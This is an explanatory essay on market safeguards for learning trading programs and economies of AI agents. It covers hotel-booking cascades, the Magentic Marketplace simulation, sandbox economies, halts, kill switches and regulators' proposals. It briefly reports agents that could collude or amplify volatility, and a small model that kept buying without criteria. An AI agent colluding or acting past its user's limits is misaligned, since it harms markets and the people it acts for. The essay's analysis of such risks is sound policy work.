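EU law doesn't yet treat learning programs as a separate category. Neither the main markets directive nor the regulation for trading firms specifically addresses AI, and the EU's AI Act doesn't class algorithmic trading as a high-risk use, though the list of high-risk uses is reviewed every year. ESMA recommends that firms cover AI in their yearly self-assessments and be able to explain how it affects their programs' decisions. CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* notes that many AI tools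 may not be explainable. It is easy to explain the decisions of a trader with a nine-entry table of estimates, but for a large neural network the best available substitute may be a record of how it behaves in the fixed test situations.

### Who could limit many firms together

The widest exposure limit on the EU's list covers one firm as a whole. But 100 learners at different firms could each stay within the 1,000-share cap and together sell 100,000 shares at the same moment. At g = 0.8, that would move the price by 5 percent instead of the intended 0.05 percent.

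The more closely learners' choices match, the less each can safely explore. Suppose 100 learners explore in the same round, each equally likely to buy or sell, and the aim is to keep their typical net flow to no more than 1,000 shares. If c is the correlation between any two learners' choices, each can trade at most 1,000/√(100 × (1 + 99c)) shares. That limit is 100 shares if the choices are independent, 30 if the correlation is 0.1 and 10 if all the learners choose alike. Net flow will exceed its typical size in some rounds, so a cautious supervisor would set the caps lower.

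A stock exchange can enforce a joint limit better than any one firm can. EU venues already set conditions for their members' order limits and can suspend members that don't comply. An exchange could give its members a shared allowance for exploration in each stock and reduce it when the order book thins. But a US stock trades on more than a dozen exchanges, so the exchanges would have to share one allowance, or a regulator would have to run it.

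A more basic difficulty is that only the firm can know which of its orders are exploratory, and sometimes it doesn't, because traders also learn from their ordinary orders. Firms would have an incentive to report as few exploratory orders as possible. An exchange could instead count every order from a program that learns while it trades, but that would also restrict a good deal of useful trading, including purchases that slow a fall in prices.

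Brokers could act sooner for the agents on their own platforms, because they see every order before it reaches the market. Besides capping exploration, a broker could assign half of the exploring agents in each round to buy a stock and the other half to sell the same number of shares, so that the planned net flow is zero. The purchases and sales would still have to execute at nearly the same time, as Citigroup's half-completed pair of orders in 2018 shows. The broker would have no control over agents at other firms.

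## Which safeguards carry over to economies of AI agents

An agent economy consists of markets in which AI agents buy, sell and negotiate with each other for people or firms. A broker sees its customers' orders before they reach an exchange, but there may be no broker or exchange if agents buy hotel rooms, groceries or computing time directly from each other. Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said in the speech *Agents of change* (2026) that consumers and merchants had so far mainly used agents for recommendations, while people still made the purchases. Technology firms, merchants and payment systems are working to automate the purchases too.

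### How one price could spread through a holiday booking

Suppose a traveller gives an assistant, a personal AI agent, $800 to book a hired car and four nights near a beach. The assistant asks three hotels' booking agents for offers, and each booking agent gets its price from a pricing agent. Rooms usually cost $120 a night, but one pricing agent, a learner, tries $150 to find out whether guests will pay that much.

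The higher price can affect other markets through the traveller's budget. At $120 a night the room costs $480, which leaves $320 for a car. At $150 it costs $600, which leaves $200. If the assistant takes the room and then finds no car for $200, the car company loses a customer. After enough such losses, the car company's pricing agent may cut its price, so testing a higher price in one market can lower the price in another.

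Rival hotels may also copy the rise. Suppose each of the other two pricing agents raises its price by a fixed fraction of the average rise at its two competitors. While the first hotel charges $30 extra, the others settle at prices $10 higher if the fraction is 0.5, $20 higher if it is 0.8 and $30 higher if it is 1. When the experiment ends and the first hotel starts following the same rule, the fraction acts as the feedback gain g. All three prices drift back to $120 if g is below 1, but stay at $150 if g is 1, even if no guest accepted the experimental offer.

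Reservations can also cause a cascade. Suppose the town has 100 rooms and 60 travellers want one each. If every assistant reserves one room while it compares offers, 40 rooms stay free. If rising prices lead each assistant to try for a second room as insurance, they seek 120 rooms in total, and the town appears full even though 60 rooms would be enough. The pricing agents respond to the apparent shortage by raising prices further, which gives the assistants another reason to keep their spare rooms. When the spare reservations expire, 40 rooms return to the market at about the same time and prices fall.

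Exploration is much cheaper here than on an exchange. The eight E-mini traders lost money on their smallest orders, which gave them a reason to limit their experiments. An agent that asks for an offer, or makes a free reservation, pays almost nothing. The results are also harder to observe. Everyone in a stock market can see a new best bid, but only one assistant may see the $150 offer. This slows the spread of the price, but a competitor who would offer $120 may never learn of the opportunity.

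### A marketplace of restaurants and their customers

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built mainly at Microsoft, for studying agents on both sides of a purchase. Assistants act for customers and service agents act for businesses. They search, exchange messages, make offers and pay through one central server.

The businesses were invented Mexican restaurants and contractors, and the larger market had 100 customers and 300 businesses. Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two features, such as live music or parking. The researchers scored each purchase as

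utility = value × fit − price

Fit is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 if it misses any. The value of a purchase is set at twice the average price of its items. An order that costs $20 on average has a value of $40, so a customer who gets it for $18 gains $22. A customer who pays $18 at a restaurant without the parking they asked for loses $18.

When the assistants received the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible total. With an ordinary text search, the commercial models did worse but still beat a buyer who knew every menu price but no features, and always chose the cheapest option. Conversation therefore helped, because the assistants could ask about features such as parking before they paid.

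When Bansal and colleagues raised the number of search results from three to 100, customers' total utility fell by 4.3 percent with GPT-4o, 44 percent with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65.4 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. They suspect that their own design caused part of the drop, because longer conversations fill the model's working memory and bring in poor early offers.

Most models contacted only a few of the businesses they found, but Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them. If all 100 customers used it and each got 100 search results, the businesses would receive 10,000 enquiries for 100 orders. A pricing agent that treated enquiries as demand would make much the same mistake as the selling program of May 2010, which treated trading volume as a sign that there were many buyers.

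All the models also strongly favoured the first offer they received, which gave fast responses a 10- to 30-fold advantage over good quality. This could badly mislead a learning agent that sells. If it tries a price of $150 and its offer happens to arrive first, the assistant will probably accept, and the seller will raise its estimate of how well $150 works. Sellers that vary their response time will learn that faster offers are accepted more often, and the market will become too fast for people to follow.

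Qwen3-14b, a small open model, failed in a way similar to Knight Capital's router. It sometimes kept buying without any criterion for choosing, and at other times stopped before paying. A cap on the number of purchases would have limited the runaway buying.

All of these models now have much stronger successors, so the effect sizes may be out of date. Each customer also had only one request, so the experiments can't show how agents would adapt to each other over many purchases. But a researcher could add learning agents to the same marketplace, since its server accepts agents of any design.

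### Sandbox economies

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets where AI agents trade with one another. It classifies these economies by origin and permeability. People may set one up deliberately, for example for safe experiments, or it may emerge as more people use agents. Permeability is the extent to which events inside the sandbox affect the human economy, and vice versa.

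They forecast that a vast and highly permeable agent economy will emerge by accident unless people change course. They acknowledge that this would amount to agents taking part in the existing economy. "Sandbox" therefore describes what they would like people to build more than what they expect to happen.

One of their proposals is a separate currency for agents. In an example much like the holiday booking, two assistants try to book the same accommodation. The one that gives way receives compensation from the other in this currency, which it can spend on another of its user's requests. Limits on exchanging the currency for ordinary money would partly insulate the human economy from a crash in the agents' economy.

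A daily limit on exchanging the currency for dollars would provide only weak insulation. Suppose people hold $10 million of the currency, and the operator lets them exchange $500,000 a day. If a cascade halves the currency's value in an hour, the limit keeps most of the selling out of other markets that day. But the holders have still lost $5 million, and a hotel that accepted the currency may be unable to pay its staff. The limit could even start a run. If everyone wanted dollars, exchanging it all would take 20 days, so each holder has a reason to exchange at the first sign of trouble. The same motive produces the magnet effect in Chen and colleagues' theory of trading halts.

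Tomašev and colleagues accept that a completely sealed sandbox would be useless, but in their view no single company controls how permeable a sandbox is. A platform that kept its agents away from real hotels and money would probably lose customers to one that didn't. They therefore see coordination as the main obstacle to building a sandbox deliberately.

Two of their other ideas, which they propose for different reasons, could also work as safeguards. They suggest giving every user's agent the same starting budget for bidding on shared resources, to make competition fairer. That would cap each agent's spending, although 100,000 agents could still bid for the same thing at once. They also want to trace credit for a result back through the chain of agents that contributed to it, so that each gets paid. Records kept for this purpose would also let an investigator follow an exploratory price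 from one agent to the next.

They illustrate the danger with high-frequency trading and the 2010 flash crash, and warn that a similar crash could spill over into the real economy. High-frequency traders probably didn't start that crash, but automated selling into an emptying order book fits the warning well enough. They also expect "high-frequency negotiation", in which assistants bargain faster and faster to get their users the best deal. They draw on Hammond and co-authors (2025), who use "destabilising dynamics" to mean feedback loops and unpredictable behaviour among systems that adapt to each other. A simple example is the two market makers that permanently switched to small orders after a temporary rise in exploration.

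### What financial markets have that agent markets lack

| | US stock market | Agent economy |
|---|---|---|
| Where trades take place | Exchanges and private venues under common rules | Platforms, websites and direct messages |
| Prices | Public quotes for identical shares | Often private offers for goods that differ |
| Who is trading | Brokers know their customers | Depends on the platform |
| Reversing a trade | Exchanges can cancel some clearly mistaken trades | Depends on each seller's refund terms |
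| Who can stop everyone | The exchanges, under a shared rule | Nobody, though a payment network could stop many |

Finance is less orderly than the table suggests. In May 2010, orders moved to other exchanges when the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in a stock, and cryptocurrency exchanges have no common halt. An agent economy can also be more orderly than the table suggests. In Magentic Marketplace, every agent registers with the server and every payment passes through it, so the operator could stop all trade at once. A single large shopping platform might have similar control over its own agents, but this is harder when a purchase involves several platforms.

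Mistakes are also harder to undo than in a stock market. Someone who buys a share by accident can usually sell it within seconds at a small loss, but a hotel room for tonight is worth nothing tomorrow. Agents in Magentic Marketplace can only search, send messages, make offers, pay and receive. There is no refund action, although researchers can add one.

| Safeguard | What it needs | What exists for agents |
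|---|---|---|
| Halt | A point that all purchases pass through | Control within one platform or payment network |
| Price band | A reference price for comparable goods | Feasible for standard goods, not for one-off deals |
| Order limit | An account or platform that can refuse an action | Some spending limits, few common limits on enquiries or reservations |
| Kill switch | An identity that covers everything an agent has started | Mostly control over one agent on one service |
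| Test environment | Simulated agents that respond realistically | Working simulations of unknown realism |
| Staged release | Control over how many agents start at once | Each provider's control over its own agents |

#### Halts

A halt on one booking platform would send assistants elsewhere within seconds. A halt at a payment network would reach far more of them, but it would also stop unrelated grocery orders and could leave purchases half finished. A traveller whose assistant has paid for a flight but not yet for a room is worse off than one who has bought neither. Citigroup had the same problem in 2018, when only half of a matched pair of orders went through. It would be safer to block new purchase chains and let those under way finish, with a cap on their remaining cost, but the payment network would need to identify which payments belong together.

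#### Price bands

An offer of $150 is 25 percent above the usual $120, so a 5 percent band would block the experiment, along with a sensible increase on the weekend of a large festival. A band could still catch a runaway loop. At the growth rate of the two Amazon booksellers, a $40 book reaches a cap of $400 after ten rounds, long before it costs millions.

An assistant can apply its own price band by comparing each offer with the others it has received. This fails if the hotels' pricing agents have copied each other's increases, because the average offer then rises too, just as the reference price in Wang and Saxena's simulation fell with the market. A price from last month is harder to shift but may be out of date.

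#### Order limits

Spending limits carry over best, because a bank or payment firm can refuse a payment without knowing anything about the wider market. Robinhood already confines its customers' agents to the money in a dedicated account. However, a spending limit has no effect on free actions, such as the unpaid reservations that caused the shortage in the town with 100 rooms. A limit of one reservation per traveller would have kept 40 of those rooms free.

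No hotel can enforce that limit alone, because it can't see reservations at the other two. A non-refundable deposit of $5 would work without a shared record. It would also restore some of the cost that discourages needless exploration on an exchange. But small charges deter people with little money more than they deter a company that runs thousands of agents.

#### Kill switches

Switching off the traveller's assistant doesn't switch off a travel agent that it has already asked to find a flight, so the instruction to stop has to reach every agent further along the chain. Payment systems already have part of what this requires. According to Bansal and colleagues, Google has developed a payment protocol with more than 60 organisations, including Mastercard and PayPal, that uses cryptographically signed "mandates". If each mandate named the original customer, and every agent in the chain had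 to present it to pay, cancelling the mandate would stop further payments, but it wouldn't cancel reservations or messages.

Many questions about identity are still open. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which monitors risks to the whole UK financial system, has identified unresolved questions about who is accountable and who pays compensation when an agent's transaction goes wrong, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). Some financial institutions have restricted outside agents' access to customer accounts.

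A provider could switch off all its agents together, but that might itself shock the market. If one company supplied 40 percent of the assistants in the town, hotels would lose 40 percent of their enquiries at once, and their pricing agents would have to work out whether demand had collapsed or the assistants had been switched off.

#### Testing and staged release

Replaying old data is even less useful here than on an exchange, because a recorded conversation doesn't show how an agent would answer a new question. Designers need simulated agents that respond, and Magentic Marketplace shows that such an environment is feasible. Putting rival companies' agents into it is harder. Jonathan Hall, an outside member of the Financial Policy Committee, argued in a 2024 speech that firms should test AI trading models extensively against each other before using them, according to Kitco (2024). Firms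 have little reason to show competitors how their agents bargain, so a regulator or another neutral body would probably have to run the tests.

A provider can release an agent to 1,000 customers before releasing it to 100,000. But no agency currently sets a pace for all providers together, so if ten of them each add 10,000 agents in the same week, the market gains 100,000 even though each followed its own release plan.

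### What officials have proposed

In June, Breeden raised market-wide guardrails, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, as a possible subject for research rather than a proposed rule. They would limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. Breeden also suggested examining whether agents' objectives could include public goals, and said that supervisors now have to ask not only whether firms use AI models properly but also whether the system can observe and contain what the models do.

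Building a public goal into an agent's objective is difficult. For example, a designer might subtract a penalty from the reward of any agent that sells during a sharp fall. If the penalty were small, the agents would still sell. If it were large, they would refuse to sell even when bad news justified it, which would keep prices wrong for longer. The agents might also sell earlier to avoid the penalty.

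BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) describes a joint project under way between the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. The project has language-model agents manage investment portfolios in a simulated market and compares their decisions with those of rule-based managers, to find out which conditions make decisions more or less correlated. A one-page overview, also titled *Project Logos*, also lists amplification under stress and possible ways of shaping the agents' behaviour as topics.

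The project should help show how often agents respond alike, which determines how well separate limits on each agent can work. Its published aims don't mention exploration. They concern investment portfolios, so the findings will apply more directly to fund managers than to shopping assistants.

Hall returned to the subject on 11 November 2026 in *Principals and Agents*, a speech listed in the Bank of England's *Speeches*. Hall warned that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity, according to Jakubowski (2026) in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*. Hall had already raised the risks of collusion and instability in the 2024 speech, and academic research at the time pointed to both, according to Kitco.

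Later that month, the committee judged that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control agents, both alone and in groups. The Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026) calls for strict access controls, monitoring and rigorous testing, including by specialist bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. It also says that the UK's rules for critical third parties, which cover outside suppliers that many financial firms depend on, would only partially address some of the risks from the most advanced AI.

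International work has concentrated on individual firms. On 10 June the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators across countries, began a consultation on sound practices for adopting AI. Business Quarter reports that the 12 practices cover areas such as management oversight, testing and incident handling. A firm could follow good practice in all these areas and still run agents that sell at the same moment as other firms' agents.

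### The case for waiting

The strongest reason to hold off on new rules is that few firms yet let AI trade on its own. In October 2025, Hall told members of Parliament that the Bank of England then saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets, according to Commons in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. In its *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026), the Bank reached a similar judgement about generative and agentic AI but warned that the risks could grow rapidly. Breeden said in June that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research.

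A survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, published in October, gives the most detailed figures. According to Business Quarter, 80 percent of the firms that answered the full survey used agents to support decisions that people still controlled. Some 46 percent had agents that could act within set restrictions, 22 percent had agents with conditional autonomy, and only 2 percent had agents with broad autonomy. The groups overlap because a firm can use several kinds of agent.

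These figures count firms, not transactions, and one large firm could account for a lot of trading. They also leave out agents that customers connect to their own accounts, as at Robinhood. An agent with narrow authority can still take part in a cascade. Sixty assistants that could each only book hotels, for up to $800, were enough to fill the town with reservations.

False halts are another reason for caution. Suppose real cascades happen in one hour out of 10,000, and a halt rule catches all of them but also stops trading by mistake in one hour out of 1,000. Over 10,000 hours, or about 14 months, the rule would stop trading about 11 times, and about ten of those halts would be false. If each false halt costs $100,000 in delayed purchases, the rule is worth having only if stopping the one real cascade saves more than $1 million. Nobody yet knows any of these numbers for an agent economy.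 In Wang and Saxena's simulated stock market, the order freeze caused false halts even in calm hours.

A third argument is that much of existing law applies whatever technology a firm uses. A limit on a broker's orders applies whether a person or an AI agent places them. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (April 2025) said that suitable regulatory controls on AI, including agents, could help mitigate the risks. In the Bank's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), experts discuss how its existing expectations for managing models apply to generative AI and to prompts.

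The argument from existing law is weaker for agents than for earlier trading programs. Some of the same experts noted that keeping a "human in the loop", a person who checks the system's decisions, becomes harder as firms adopt agents. Breeden thinks it unrealistic to rely on a person for every action an agent takes, and doubts whether rules that weren't written for autonomous agents will remain sufficient. Financial rules also don't cover agents outside finance. They bind a bank that makes a payment for an assistant, but not the hotel's pricing agent that set the price.

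The House of Commons Treasury Committee accused the Bank of England of a "wait-and-see" approach. The Bank rejected this in a letter published in April, pointing to its scenario analysis and simulations, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). Both are partly right, since the Bank is doing the research but hasn't proposed a market-wide halt for AI agents.

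Waiting makes more sense for a market-wide halt than for spending caps, reservation limits and a record of who authorised each purchase. A halt needs thresholds, and regulators chose poor ones for stocks even with the 1987 crash to learn from. The other safeguards don't depend on an estimate of the feedback gain, and they are easier to introduce before incompatible systems spread. Breeden warned that AI firms and payment companies were each developing their own protocols, which could divide the market into closed systems. Cancelling one traveller's purchase chain could then require the cooperation of every company whose agents took part in it.
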